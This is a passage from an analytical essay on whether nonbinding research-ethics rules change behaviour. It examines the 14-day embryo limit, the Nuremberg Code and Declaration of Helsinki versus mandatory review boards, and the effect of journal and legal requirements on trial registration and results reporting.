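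Both teams were surprised to find that the embryo could organize itself for nearly two weeks without any signals from a mother's body. Brivanlou told PBS that he almost fell off his chair. He thought the process might continue well past day 14. He called stopping "probably the toughest decision I've made in my scientific career" in KPBS's *Embryo Experiments Reveal Earliest Human Development, But Stir Ethical Debate*, a radio reporter's account of a visit to his laboratory in 2017.

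### Whether the guidance stopped the New York team

The New York experiment clearly shows two of the four signs of a real effect. No statute set a 14-day limit for the team, and they named the guidelines in the paper itself, not just in interviews afterwards. It is less clear whether they could have continued, or whether they gave up much by stopping.

By day 14 the New York cultures no longer resembled real embryos in any way the team could interpret. Deglincerti and colleagues suspected that the flat dish was the cause, since an embryo in the womb grows in three dimensions. BioNews' *Human embryos grown in lab for 13 days* reported that older embryos also need a mix of hormones and nutrients from the mother that nobody had identified. The team would probably have learned little from a few more days in the same dish.

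But when cultures fail, a laboratory normally changes the conditions and tries again, and the limit ruled that out after day 14. The team therefore gave up mainly the chance to improve its method, rather than any particular result. *Opening the black box*, a 2019 review, points to one question the limit left open: whether a primitive streak, which had not formed in these cultures by day 14, would have formed later.

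Other people might have stopped Brivanlou if he had tried to continue:

- Rockefeller's ethics committee had approved the project, and the university had its own policy on embryo research. If that policy included the 14-day limit, he would have had to defy his employer.
- The stem cell committee that Rockefeller shared with neighboring institutions was the kind of body the 2005 guidelines had called for. It decided that the project did not need its approval, because nobody was making or using stem cells.
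- The money came from a private foundation and the university's own private funds. Neither donor was likely to welcome a scandal.
- *Nature*, which published the paper, might well have refused one about a 16-day embryo.

A university, donor or editor who objected to growing embryos to day 16 would probably have done so because of the 14-day limit, and without it would have had no reason to single out a particular day. These pressures therefore do not compete with the guidance as an explanation in the way a statute would.

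The Cambridge team could have been prosecuted for going past day 14, while the New York team could not. The two stopped within about a day of each other, which suggests that the threat of prosecution added little. But the guidance applied to both laboratories, so the comparison provides no evidence of what scientists would have done without it.

The teams were not independent either. The Cambridge laboratory taught its method to Alessia Deglincerti of the New York team. *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* describes this favorably because it allowed a second group to check the findings. Zernicka-Goetz was also an author of both papers. If the New York team had continued to day 16, the result would have carried the name of a scientist who needed a British license for her own work. British law may therefore have had some influence in New York.

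Even with these doubts, the guidance best explains why the New York team stopped on the day it did. Failing cultures might have ended the experiment on day 12 or day 17, and distaste for embryo research would have prevented it from starting. The experiment does not show whether researchers would have kept to the limit if they had been more tempted to continue, for example if the cultures had been thriving on day 14.

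It is also hard to know whether anyone has since gone further. According to a photo caption in KPBS's story, Brivanlou's team kept embryos alive beyond 14 days, but the article and the paper both contradict this. British laboratories work under license, so a regulator can examine their records. No federal agency licenses privately funded embryo research in the United States, and a team that passed day 14 would have good reason not to publish.

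### Calls to change the limit

The campaign to revise the limit began as soon as the limit started to constrain research. Alongside the New York paper, *Nature* ran a commentary that called for the rule to be reappraised. One of the commentary's three authors, Amy Wilkerson, worked at Rockefeller. By 2018, *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* was arguing for doubling the limit.

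Supporters of a longer limit argue that studying the third and fourth weeks of development could help explain miscarriage, infertility and birth defects. They add that the embryos come from couples who have finished fertility treatment, and that clinics would otherwise destroy them. Opponents of all embryo research reply that a longer limit would only make an existing wrong worse. Some people who accept the research are also uneasy. The Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely told KPBS he worried that beyond 14 days scientists might be using something well on the way to being human purely as an experimental animal.

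In 2021 the ISSCR removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called for a public discussion in each country and said that specialist reviewers could consider longer experiments where public support was broad and local law permitted them. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, a 2021 article, likewise argues that any reassessment needs wide public participation.

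The ISSCR did not set a new number, and its guidance lost much of what Warnock had valued in the 14-day limit. It is easy to check whether an embryo has been grown for more than 14 days, but people can argue indefinitely about whether public support is broad, so a determined laboratory could claim to have met that condition.

In 2023 the British regulator asked the government to modernize the 1990 act, and in 2024 it recommended replacing the 14-day limit with one of 28 days, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. An international group of experts has since proposed a roadmap to the same limit. Only Parliament can change the act, and so far it has kept the 14-day limit.

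The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, is reviewing the rule to advise the government. It published two background briefings in November 2025 and has consulted the public, partly through a citizens' summit of more than 100 people. It promised its final report for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published it by early December. In a June 2026 briefing, the council wrote that British scientists now destroy embryos at day 14 because of the law, not technical limits. On its *Public dialogue* pages, it says more cautiously that recent advances may make longer growth possible.

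### Embryo models

Some researchers have found a way to study later development without breaking the rule. By 2017 Brivanlou's laboratory was getting human stem cells to arrange themselves into structures that resemble early embryos, and some had shown the first signs of a primitive streak. His colleague Mijo Simunovic told KPBS that the 14-day rule did not apply to these structures. Other scientists and ethicists disagreed, because a close enough model of an embryo might amount to an embryo.

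Counting days doesn't work for a structure made from stem cells, because the 14 days run from fertilization and the structure was never fertilized. If it starts out resembling a week-old embryo, it could reach the forbidden stage in much less than two weeks.

In Britain these models fall outside the 1990 act. Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code for them in 2024. The Nuffield Council supports the code for now but doubts that voluntary rules will be enough in the long run. It also opposes treating the models as embryos in law, because a similar interpretation in Australia has effectively halted the research there.

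### Revision or retreat

Critics of the calls for revision argue that a limit means little if scientists want to change it as soon as they reach it. Cohen answers that there is nothing wrong with waiting to re-examine a rule until there is a practical need. Debra Mathews, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, adds that people often make a decision, learn more and then revise it.

Which side is right depends partly on what the limit was for. The biological facts behind it are much the same as in 1979, but scientists could now learn more by growing embryos for longer. That is a good reason to extend the limit for someone who thinks an embryo's moral importance grows gradually and has to be weighed against the benefits of research, but not for someone who accepted 14 days because they believe an individual human being exists from then on.

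The calls for revision also strengthen the evidence that the limit had an effect. Scientists seldom campaign against a rule that doesn't restrict their work, so the campaign suggests that the limit was preventing research they wanted to do. The New York team stopped its experiment before arguing for a change to the limit, as supporters of open revision would hope.

However, the critics have a point about who revises the limit. The ISSCR, whose members include the scientists the limit restrains, relaxed its version five years after the limit began to constrain research, while the British statute is unchanged after ten. Brivanlou himself told PBS that scientists should answer questions from the sidelines and leave the decision to others. The limit would face a harder test in a country with no statute if the public discussion went against extending it, because laboratories there would then have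 to keep stopping at day 14 with little prospect of a change.

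## Codes for research on people before and after ethics committees became compulsory

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos was standard guidance before any laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. Codes for research on people were harder to put into practice, because doctors were already experimenting on patients when the first codes appeared.

The history of these codes also comes close to a before-and-after test. American researchers had the Nuremberg Code from 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki from 1964, but in most hospitals nobody had to approve an experiment in advance. In 1966 the Public Health Service, the federal agency that includes the NIH, made committee review a condition of its grants, and in 1974 Congress wrote the requirement into law. If the codes had been enough by themselves, the later rules should have changed little.

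### Two codes without an enforcer

The Nuremberg Code begins by calling the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Under its other conditions, which apply even when the subject consents, animal studies should come first, the risk must not outweigh the importance of the problem, and the subject may quit at any time. The judges included the Code in their verdict but did not mention it in their findings against particular defendants. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the Code's legal force was therefore never well established, and neither American nor German national law incorporated it.

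American doctors had little reason to regard the Nuremberg Code as foreign. *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* (Moreno, 1997) traces most of its key language to Andrew Ivy, the physician whom the American Medical Association sent to the trial as an expert witness. The association had approved a shorter version of Ivy's rules in December 1946, eight months before the verdict.

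The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, discussed its own code for ten years before adopting the Declaration of Helsinki. The 1964 text sets looser rules for doctors who do research on their own patients. If an experiment might also help the patient, the doctor should obtain consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology", which leaves much to the doctor's judgment.

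Neither text originally called for researchers to show their plans to anyone else or set up a body to hear complaints or punish offenders.

### Why American doctors thought the Code was for other people

Most commentators think the Nuremberg Code had almost no effect on American research in its early years. Jay Katz, a physician who wrote about research ethics, summed up the prevailing attitude as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". Moreno lists several reasons why the Code had so little effect. The crimes were so extreme that they seemed irrelevant to civilized scientists, and a concentration camp was nothing like a hospital. Doctors also thought the Hippocratic tradition was enough to keep them honest. Finally, the Code's absolute requirement that subjects themselves consent appeared to rule out research on children, which doctors had long done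 and considered important.

ACHRE, a federal advisory committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments in the 1990s, found that researchers who worked with healthy volunteers had a tradition of asking for consent that went back to at least about 1900. Those who worked with sick patients followed a tradition in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. The Code did not distinguish between healthy and sick subjects, so following it required the most change from researchers who saw themselves as treating patients.

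Some officials took the Code more seriously than doctors did, though mostly in secret. In 1950 military planners wanted to expose prisoners to radiation to learn how much an aircrew could tolerate. Shields Warren, the chief of biology and medicine at the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that the United States had just tried Germans "for doing exactly the same thing". Two years later a Pentagon lawyer, Stephen Jackson, advised that the Code already had international legal standing and that the military should adopt all of it. The secretary of defense adopted it in February 1953 and added a requirement for written consent.

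Five years after that, the Army secretly gave LSD to James Stanley, a sergeant who had volunteered to test protective clothing. He sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that soldiers could not claim damages for injuries connected with their service. His case is stronger evidence against the Code's influence than the indifference of civilian doctors, because the Army's own department had adopted the Code as policy. But officials had debated the policy in classified meetings, and nobody outside could hold the Army to it.

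Researchers did react when the Code seemed likely to become binding. Harvard had been able to disregard it for fourteen years when, in 1961, administrators at the medical school noticed that the Army's research contracts now included a clause that essentially repeated it. An assistant dean, Joseph Gardella, objected that the judges had written the Code in response to Nazi atrocities and that it did not necessarily suit American medicine. Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist on the school's administrative board, agreed to draft a replacement, and the Army soon let Harvard use its own principles instead.

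### Beecher's 22 examples

Four years later, Henry Beecher became the best-known critic of American research on patients. He described his concerns at a conference in 1965, and newspapers reported them. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, but *The New England Journal of Medicine* published it in June 1966 as "Ethics and Clinical Research".

The paper described 22 experiments at prominent institutions. Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017) lists some of them: researchers withheld treatment from people with typhoid and rheumatic fever, infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, and injected live cancer cells into people who did not know what they were receiving.

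Beecher chose the examples himself, so they show that such experiments happened but not how often. The historian David Rothman reports in *Strangers at the Bedside* that Beecher started with 17 cases, easily expanded the list to 50, and cut it to 22 for publication. Only two of the 50 mentioned consent. Beecher gave no references, so readers could not look up the studies and judge them.

For something closer to a sample, he also read 100 consecutive studies that an excellent journal had published in 1964, and thought that 12 of them seemed unethical. He argued that the problem was serious even if he was wrong about three quarters of those. This was one man's reading of one journal, but it suggests that between 3% and 12% of published studies were unethical.

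These figures are evidence about the Nuremberg Code but provide almost none about the Declaration of Helsinki, because researchers must have planned nearly all of those 100 studies before the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration in June 1964. They show that 17 years after the Code, its rule on consent was still not normal practice, even among researchers who published in leading journals.

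Beecher called informed consent important but thought that patients had a more reliable safeguard in an "intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible investigator". He did not conclude that researchers needed an enforcer. But his own examples came from respected investigators at leading institutions, which is a strong argument against relying on the investigator to protect patients.

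### The Tuskegee study

The Public Health Service ran the most notorious American experiment on people. In 1932 its doctors began following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and about 200 men without it, to see how the disease progresses untreated. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin from them even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s.

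The doctors published their results in journals for decades, so none of this was secret within medicine. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a heart specialist in Detroit, wrote to one of the doctors that he was shocked, and she filed the letter without answering. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease for the Service in San Francisco, complained to his superiors in 1966. In 1969 a government panel considered whether to treat the men and decided to continue the study. Buxtun eventually went to a reporter, the Associated Press published the story in July 1972, and the government ended the study within months.

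When the Tuskegee syphilis study ended in 1972, the Nuremberg Code was 25 years old and the Declaration of Helsinki eight. The study clearly violated both, and there is no sign that either slowed it. It continued for six years after the Public Health Service made ethics review compulsory for the institutions it funded. That rule applied to grants, so it did not cover this study, which the Service ran itself.

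### How a funder made review compulsory

The 1966 rule came from inside the government. *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) reconstructs its origins from documents and interviews with the officials responsible. When the NIH opened its own research hospital in 1953, it required a committee to review all experiments on healthy volunteers and any unusually hazardous ones on patients, but it set no such rule for the universities it funded. In the late 1950s it considered adopting the Nuremberg Code for them, but gave up because officials could not devise one code to suit every kind of experiment.

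Several events made the NIH's director, James Shannon, want to do more. A surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone, and Shannon saw no prospect that it would help the patient or produce new knowledge. In 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher, arranged for patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn to be injected with live cancer cells, a case Beecher later included in his paper. Doctors told the patients to expect an experiment but did not mention cancer. The Public Health Service had helped to pay for the research, and when a related lawsuit began, the hospital demanded that the Service take over the hospital's defense. The Service refused, but its lawyers recognized the legal risk.

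New York State censured Southam and put him on probation, but ACHRE records that the American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice president in 1967 and that he became its president a year later. Peer pressure worked well enough in the recombinant DNA pause, but Southam's peers did not seem to think he had done anything very serious.

James Shannon, the director of the NIH, asked an internal group to study the problem. The group advised the NIH against imposing its own standards because it thought they would delay and distort research. Shannon found this advice "wholly unsatisfactory" and took the matter to the Public Health Service's advisory council. In December 1965 the council resolved that the Service should support research on people only if the investigator's colleagues had reviewed the plan first.

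The surgeon general, who headed the Public Health Service, made this policy on February 8, 1966. Each institution had to set up a committee to consider the rights and welfare of the subjects, how the researcher would obtain consent, and the risks and possible benefits. The Service's *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (1966) tightened the procedure in July. From November, the Service would not consider an application for research on people unless it had approved the institution's arrangements for reviewing all such work.

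Beecher's paper appeared four months after the first version of this rule, so it cannot have caused the rule, though his 1965 talk may have added to the pressure. The officials do not seem to have relied on the Declaration of Helsinki, although it had come out early enough to influence them. Shannon told the council that existing codes and declarations had been written for particular circumstances and did not apply generally. The Service let each institution choose its own ethical principles, provided a committee reviewed the research.

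### From grant condition to law

In May 1974 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare turned its policy into regulations. *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974) required a committee to approve any work funded by the department's grants and contracts that put people at risk before the work began. In July, with Tuskegee still fresh in people's minds, Congress passed the National Research Act. It required institutions seeking Public Health Service money for research on people to have review boards, and created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind the rules.

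The commission's answer was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Ethical Principles and Guidelines* (1978), better known as the Belmont Report. It names the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki among the best-known codes, but finds that specific rules are often inadequate in complex cases and sometimes conflict. In their place it offers three broad principles:

- Respect for persons, which requires researchers to let people decide for themselves and to protect those who can't.
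- Beneficence, which requires them to limit harm and weigh it against the expected benefits.
- Justice, which concerns who bears the risks of research and who gains from it.

Federal agencies revised their regulations with these principles in mind, and in 1991 more than a dozen of them adopted shared rules known as the Common Rule.

The World Medical Association added committee review to the Declaration of Helsinki in 1975, nine years after the American funder had required it. The association told researchers to send their plans to an independent committee for "consideration, comment and guidance", but did not require the committee's approval. In another clause, it asked journals to reject reports of research that violated the Declaration.

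### How far review and consent spread

The best baseline is a 1962 survey that Frankel describes. Researchers at Boston University wrote to 86 university departments of medicine, and 52 replied. Fifteen years after the Nuremberg Code, nine of the 52 (17%) had a written procedure for research on people, and two of those procedures applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments (31%) used special consent forms. The true percentages may have been lower, since departments with nothing to report had less reason to reply.

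By 1978 review boards operated at about 500 institutions. The national commission found that most of these institutions had had boards for many years before the 1974 act required them (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 1978). The obvious explanation is that the Public Health Service had made review a condition of its grants. Congress made the requirement harder to reverse, but the funder had already spread it to most of these institutions.

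The two figures are not quite comparable, because one counts medical departments and the other counts institutions of many kinds. Other pressures also grew during those years. A 1962 drug law had required consent in tests of experimental drugs, and hospitals had seen the Brooklyn case end in a reportedly large settlement. Even so, few departments had written procedures after fifteen years with only the Code, while committees were common within a decade of the grant condition.

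It is less certain that subjects became better informed. Moreno reports that the hundreds of patients ACHRE interviewed in the 1990s varied widely in their understanding of research, although most trusted the doctors and hospitals involved. A committee can require a consent form more easily than it can ensure that a frightened patient understands it. Committee review also depends on honest paperwork, and in the 2018 gene-editing case the ethics approval was allegedly forged.

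### What the declarations and the law each contributed

The declarations supplied much of the language for later rules. The Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent the first condition of research, and later American rules kept consent at the center. Moreno argues that even people who resisted the Code found this principle hard to ignore. Over the decades, doctors came to apply it to prisoners, then to healthy volunteers, then to patients who could not benefit from an experiment, and finally to those who might. He also attributes much of this change to scandals such as Tuskegee, so the Code may have mattered mainly as a standard people could use once a scandal had prompted them to look for one.

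The declarations deserve less credit for committee review of studies before they begin. The NIH was using committees in its own hospital eleven years before the first version of the Declaration of Helsinki, which did not mention them. Helsinki's contribution after 1975 was to recommend the practice to doctors in countries where the NIH funded little or no research.

Law and control over funding gave regulators the power to stop research, which no declaration could do. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma experiment at Johns Hopkins University. Federal regulators suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. However, a review board had approved the experiment, so compulsory review had not prevented her death.

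The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki brought it closer to the law by stating that ethics committees must have the right to withdraw approval and suspend ongoing research, as American boards had been able to do for decades. Committees still get their power from a government, a funder or an employer. The revision also extended the Declaration's principles from physicians to everyone involved in medical research.

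### The dispute over placebos

In the late 1990s the Declaration of Helsinki came into conflict with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had been using it. The FDA accepted some foreign drug studies only if they followed the 1989 version of the Declaration or the local law, whichever protected subjects better. This gave the nonbinding text force, because a company that ignored it might not be able to use the study to win US approval.

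The trouble began with HIV trials in poor countries. In 1994 researchers showed that giving pregnant women with HIV a long course of the drug AZT cut the risk of infecting their babies from about 25% to 8%. The course cost around $800 per mother and child, far more than most African or Asian health systems could pay. Researchers therefore tested shorter, cheaper courses in more than a dozen trials, many of which gave the comparison group a placebo.

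Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, argued in 1997 that these trials would let babies contract a preventable infection. They said that nobody would have allowed the trials in the United States and that the researchers could have compared the short course with the long one. Marcia Angell, the executive editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the trials to the Tuskegee study. Defenders replied that the women would have had no AZT without the trials, that local authorities had approved them, and that health ministries needed to know whether a course they could afford was better than no treatment. A trial in Thailand soon found that a short course halved the infection rate.

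The main question was whether researchers owe the comparison group the best treatment available anywhere or only what patients would otherwise receive where they live. The second standard permits useful trials but also lets a rich sponsor take advantage of its subjects' poverty. In October 2000 the World Medical Association chose the first standard. Under its revised text, researchers should test a new treatment against the "best current" one, and placebos remained acceptable where no proven treatment existed.

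That wording also affected trials in rich countries, and the FDA had a scientific objection to it. In some conditions, such as depression, many patients improve on a placebo, and even effective drugs often do no better than placebo in a particular trial. If a new antidepressant does as well as an old one, either both drugs worked in that trial or neither did, and a placebo group helps show which. Supporters of the 2000 wording could answer that a regulator's wish for clearer data does not justify leaving sick people untreated, an argument that is strongest when the illness can kill or cause permanent harm.

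The association relaxed its rule on placebos within two years. A note of clarification, which its assembly adopted in 2002, allowed placebos despite a proven treatment if there were compelling scientific reasons, *or* if the condition was minor and patients faced no extra risk of serious or irreversible harm. Read literally, the note allowed a placebo even in a serious disease if the scientific reason was good enough. In October 2008 the association changed the rule to require both a compelling reason and no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The 2024 revision keeps both requirements.

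The FDA never adopted the 2000 text of the Declaration. FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against "The Constant Gardener" Perception* reports that the agency portrayed the recent changes as an attack on placebos that could make it harder to judge new drugs. In April 2008 the FDA issued a rule dropping the Declaration altogether for the minority of foreign studies that companies had run without first filing for its permission to test the drug. From that October, the rule (Federal Register, 2008) replaced it with "good clinical practice", a set of standards for running trials that includes approval by an independent ethics committee. *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* (2008) reported health advocates' complaints that the change weakened ethical protections.

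The FDA kept committee review, which fitted its own system, but freed itself from the Declaration of Helsinki, which had begun to restrict the kind of evidence the agency wanted. It could do this easily because it had always decided which version of the Declaration counted. According to an FDA information sheet still online in 2013, some foreign studies of medical devices had to follow the 1983 version, by then three decades old.

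The Declaration's 2000 wording did not end the use of placebos where treatments exist. Companies kept testing new antidepressants against them, and the FDA kept approving drugs on that evidence. It is harder to tell whether the wording reduced placebo use. A fair test would count trials for the same conditions before and after 2000, and separate the Declaration's influence from that of better treatments, which make patients less willing to risk a placebo. It would also include trials outside the FDA's reach, where a local ethics committee might have enforced wording that the FDA rejected.

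## Journals and trial registries as enforcers

In 1975 the World Medical Association asked journals to reject reports of unethical research. Journal editors had more power over scientists than the association did, because researchers need published papers to get jobs, promotions and grants. A rejection can waste years of work, so a condition editors announce in advance acts much like a penalty, even though no court enforces it.

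A journal's threat to refuse a paper is weak if only that journal makes it, because the authors can submit elsewhere. It also tends to come too late, since editors usually first hear of a study when it is finished. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors got around both problems by jointly announcing that they would publish only trials registered before the first patient enrolled.

### Eighteen years of appeals and one deadline

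Registering a clinical trial means entering it in a public database, with a description of the treatment, the patients and the outcomes the researchers plan to measure. The main purpose is to stop bad results from disappearing. If a company runs five trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does. A registry can't make the company publish the other three, but it lets everyone know they exist.

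Researchers had long asked for trial registration. *Update on Trials Registration* (2007), by the journal editors Laine, Horton and colleagues, cites a 1986 appeal for an international registry. In 1997 Congress made registration compulsory for some trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the National Library of Medicine opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Yet in 2004 registration was still "largely voluntary", according to ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, and registries held only a small proportion of trials.

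The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) issued a joint statement on trial registration. Its 11 member journals, including *The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the time enrollment began. Researchers had until September 13, 2005 to register trials already under way.

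A researcher starting a trial that summer could not know how it would turn out or which journal might accept it. Registering only required filling in a form, and a researcher who didn't do so could never publish the trial in the most prestigious journals, because a trial cannot be registered in advance once it has started. Even a slim hope of publishing in *The Lancet* was therefore a good reason to register.

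### What happened in the summer of 2005

Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked at the library that runs the registry, measured the response in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005). Between May 20, about four months before the September 13 deadline, and October 11, four weeks after it, the number of registered studies rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Most of the new registrations came in the weeks around the deadline.

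Some of these studies only observed patients. Among those that tested a treatment, the increase varied enormously with who was registering:

| Who registered the trial | May 20 | October 11 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, including the NIH | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1 times |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3 times |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 17.7 times |

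The study had no comparison group, and any of several other events could have persuaded companies to register more trials. Drug companies were in trouble over undisclosed safety problems, notably with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx. In January 2005, the industry's trade associations published a joint position on disclosing trials. Senators introduced a bill on access to clinical trials in February, and members of the House followed in June.

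But none of these explanations shows why registrations peaked in mid-September, a date that mattered only because the editors had chosen it, or why universities, which had not been hiding data about Vioxx, increased their registrations far more than companies did. The 1997 law can't be the reason either, because among companies' trials it covered only those that needed the FDA's permission to test a new drug. Trials outside that category made up 4% of the companies' registered trials in May, but 45% of those they added over the summer.

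Evidence from Japan, where American scandals and bills should have mattered less, supports this. Registrations in a Japanese registry also peaked around September 2005, and *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* describes the editors' announcement as the most important cause. The registry had opened only that June, so its newness may explain some of the peak.

The 73% increase overstates the lasting change, because researchers were clearing a backlog of trials already under way, which had to be registered by the September deadline. In Japan, registrations fell after the peak to fewer than 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. In the United States, the higher rate lasted. ClinicalTrials.gov had averaged roughly 50 new studies a week between 2000 and May 2005. Laine and colleagues report that by April 2007 it held more than 40,000 studies and was adding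 over 200 a week. By then scores of other journals had adopted the rule, but Congress did not pass its broader law on trial reporting until later that year.

The response to the journals' registration requirement is some of the best evidence that a rule without legal force changed what researchers did. Registrations were easy to count, and they rose at the deadline, most of all among universities and foundations, which had registered few trials until then. But the requirement was small. Although some sponsors worried about revealing their plans to competitors, nobody had to give up an experiment.

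### Registered on paper

Some companies registered trials without revealing much about them. In May 2005, 91% of Merck's drug and vaccine trials in the registry listed the treatment under a vague term such as "investigational drug". By October Merck had cut that to under 1%, but the figure was still 21% for GlaxoSmithKline and 11% for Pfizer.

The editors also wanted each entry to give the trial's primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers would judge the treatment. Without that, a company can measure a dozen things and report whichever looks best. The registry did not require it, and companies left it blank in 24% of the trials they added that summer. Novartis filled it in for 8 of its 239 trials. Zarin and colleagues read 657 of the entries that the ten largest drug companies did fill in and found that only 31% named both a specific measure and when the researchers would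 take it.

Journals did not always enforce the rule. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study which found that 28% of the trials in ten leading general and specialty journals were unregistered. Another study found that 39% of published trials in MEDLINE, a much broader index of medical journals, were unregistered. An editor has a reason to overlook a missing registration number when a paper reports a striking result, since a competing journal might take it.

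### Posting results when no journal checks

Registration shows that a trial exists, but doctors also need to know what it found. The Declaration of Helsinki has for years called on researchers to make negative as well as positive results public, and several bodies have set deadlines for posting a summary in a registry, usually a year after the trial is complete. Journals did not make posting a summary a condition of publication. In 2007 the ICMJE's members even warned researchers that if they posted more than a brief summary, editors might treat the results as already published.

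The duty to post results therefore offers a rough comparison with the duty to register:

| Rule | Trials examined | Results posted |
|---|---|---|
| WHO standards | About 1,600 trials by 30 British universities, October 2020 | 1.6% in line with the standards |
| European Commission guidance | 7,274 trials with results due, 2018 | 49.5% |
| US law | 4,209 trials with results due, September 2019 | 40.9% on time, 63.8% at any time |

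The WHO standards come from a joint statement of May 2017. WHO (2017) announced that signatories such as the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and Britain's Medical Research Council had promised to develop policies within 12 months requiring researchers to register every trial they supported and disclose the results. The British figure comes from *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which examined the universities that received the most money from the Medical Research Council. The measure is harsh because it counted only results on the American registry, giving universities no credit for publishing a trial in a journal or posting it elsewhere, and because it included trials the signatories had not funded. Still, only four of the overdue trials fell under the American law. For the others, no British or European law required the universities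 to post a summary there, and hardly any did so to the WHO's standard.

Part of the problem was that funders were slow to turn the statement into rules for their grantees. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, reports in *Medical research funders worldwide commit to boosting clinical trial reporting* that by 2022 major European funders had adopted on average 36% of the policies the WHO recommends. A year later the figure had risen to 49%, an increase the group attributes to its own letters pointing out the gaps. Large American funders averaged 37% in a 2024 study. Not all of these funders had signed the statement, and the signatories varied. TranspariMED credits the Wellcome Trust with strong policies and accuses the Gates Foundation of breaking its promise. Fourteen funders made a similar commitment in 2025, but only to "working towards" the 12-month deadline.

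Compliance with Europe's guidance was higher, mainly because of companies. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* that commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their trials. Universities, hospitals, governments and charities had posted results for 11% of theirs, according to Times Higher Education's *European universities failing to report clinical trial results*.

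The researchers also built a website that tracked compliance and ranked sponsors by name. *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center* notes that reporting on the European register later rose to 84%. The website may have embarrassed some universities into acting, but European regulations threatening fines were also on their way, and it is hard to separate the two effects. Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *Key Finding* that sponsors in Europe now post only 48% of results within the legal time limit, and that the European Medicines Agency is bringing in new enforcement measures. That isn't necessarily a decline, because the 84% probably includes results that sponsors posted late.

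### A law without fines

The American figures are the most surprising, because Congress made posting results legally required for many trials in 2007. Detailed rules did not take effect until 2017, when they let the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due to report results under those rules. Sponsors had broken the law in 2,487 of 4,209 cases. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but there was no public record of any enforcement action. The agency had told them in 2018 that it aimed for "voluntary compliance".

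The FDA has since become a little more active. It issued its first public notice of noncompliance in 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and disclosed that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. The comparable share in 2019 was 36%, although the two counts used different methods. Al-Faruque (2026) found in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* that the agency's website showed no fines in the previous five years. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October.

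The law influenced when sponsors posted results, even though many missed its one-year deadline. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors posted far more results as the deadline approached, and that half had posted within 424 days, about two months late. Without the law, there would be no reason for results to bunch around the deadline.

Compliance was high among sponsors that also needed the FDA to approve their products. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind new approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had posted results for all 41 of the trials that fell under the 2007 law. A similar study of high-risk heart devices, *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials that supported FDA*, found results for 98 of 117 trials, or 84%. A company that needs the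 FDA's approval for its next drug has good reason to comply, whether or not the agency issues fines. These companies were probably also better organized than most sponsors, and a company whose drug has just been approved usually has favorable results to post.

The contrast with registration is inexact because writing up results takes more work than filling in a registration form, and nobody knows what share of all trials researchers registered in 2005. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* measured both duties in the same group of 1,091 trials, which finished between 2014 and 2017 at seven universities. Researchers had registered 64% of the trials in advance, posted summary results for 46%, and published 69% as journal articles. Although the law did not cover all of these trials, academics published articles, which helped their careers, more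 often than they posted results, which only a registry requested.

### Organ transplant papers from China

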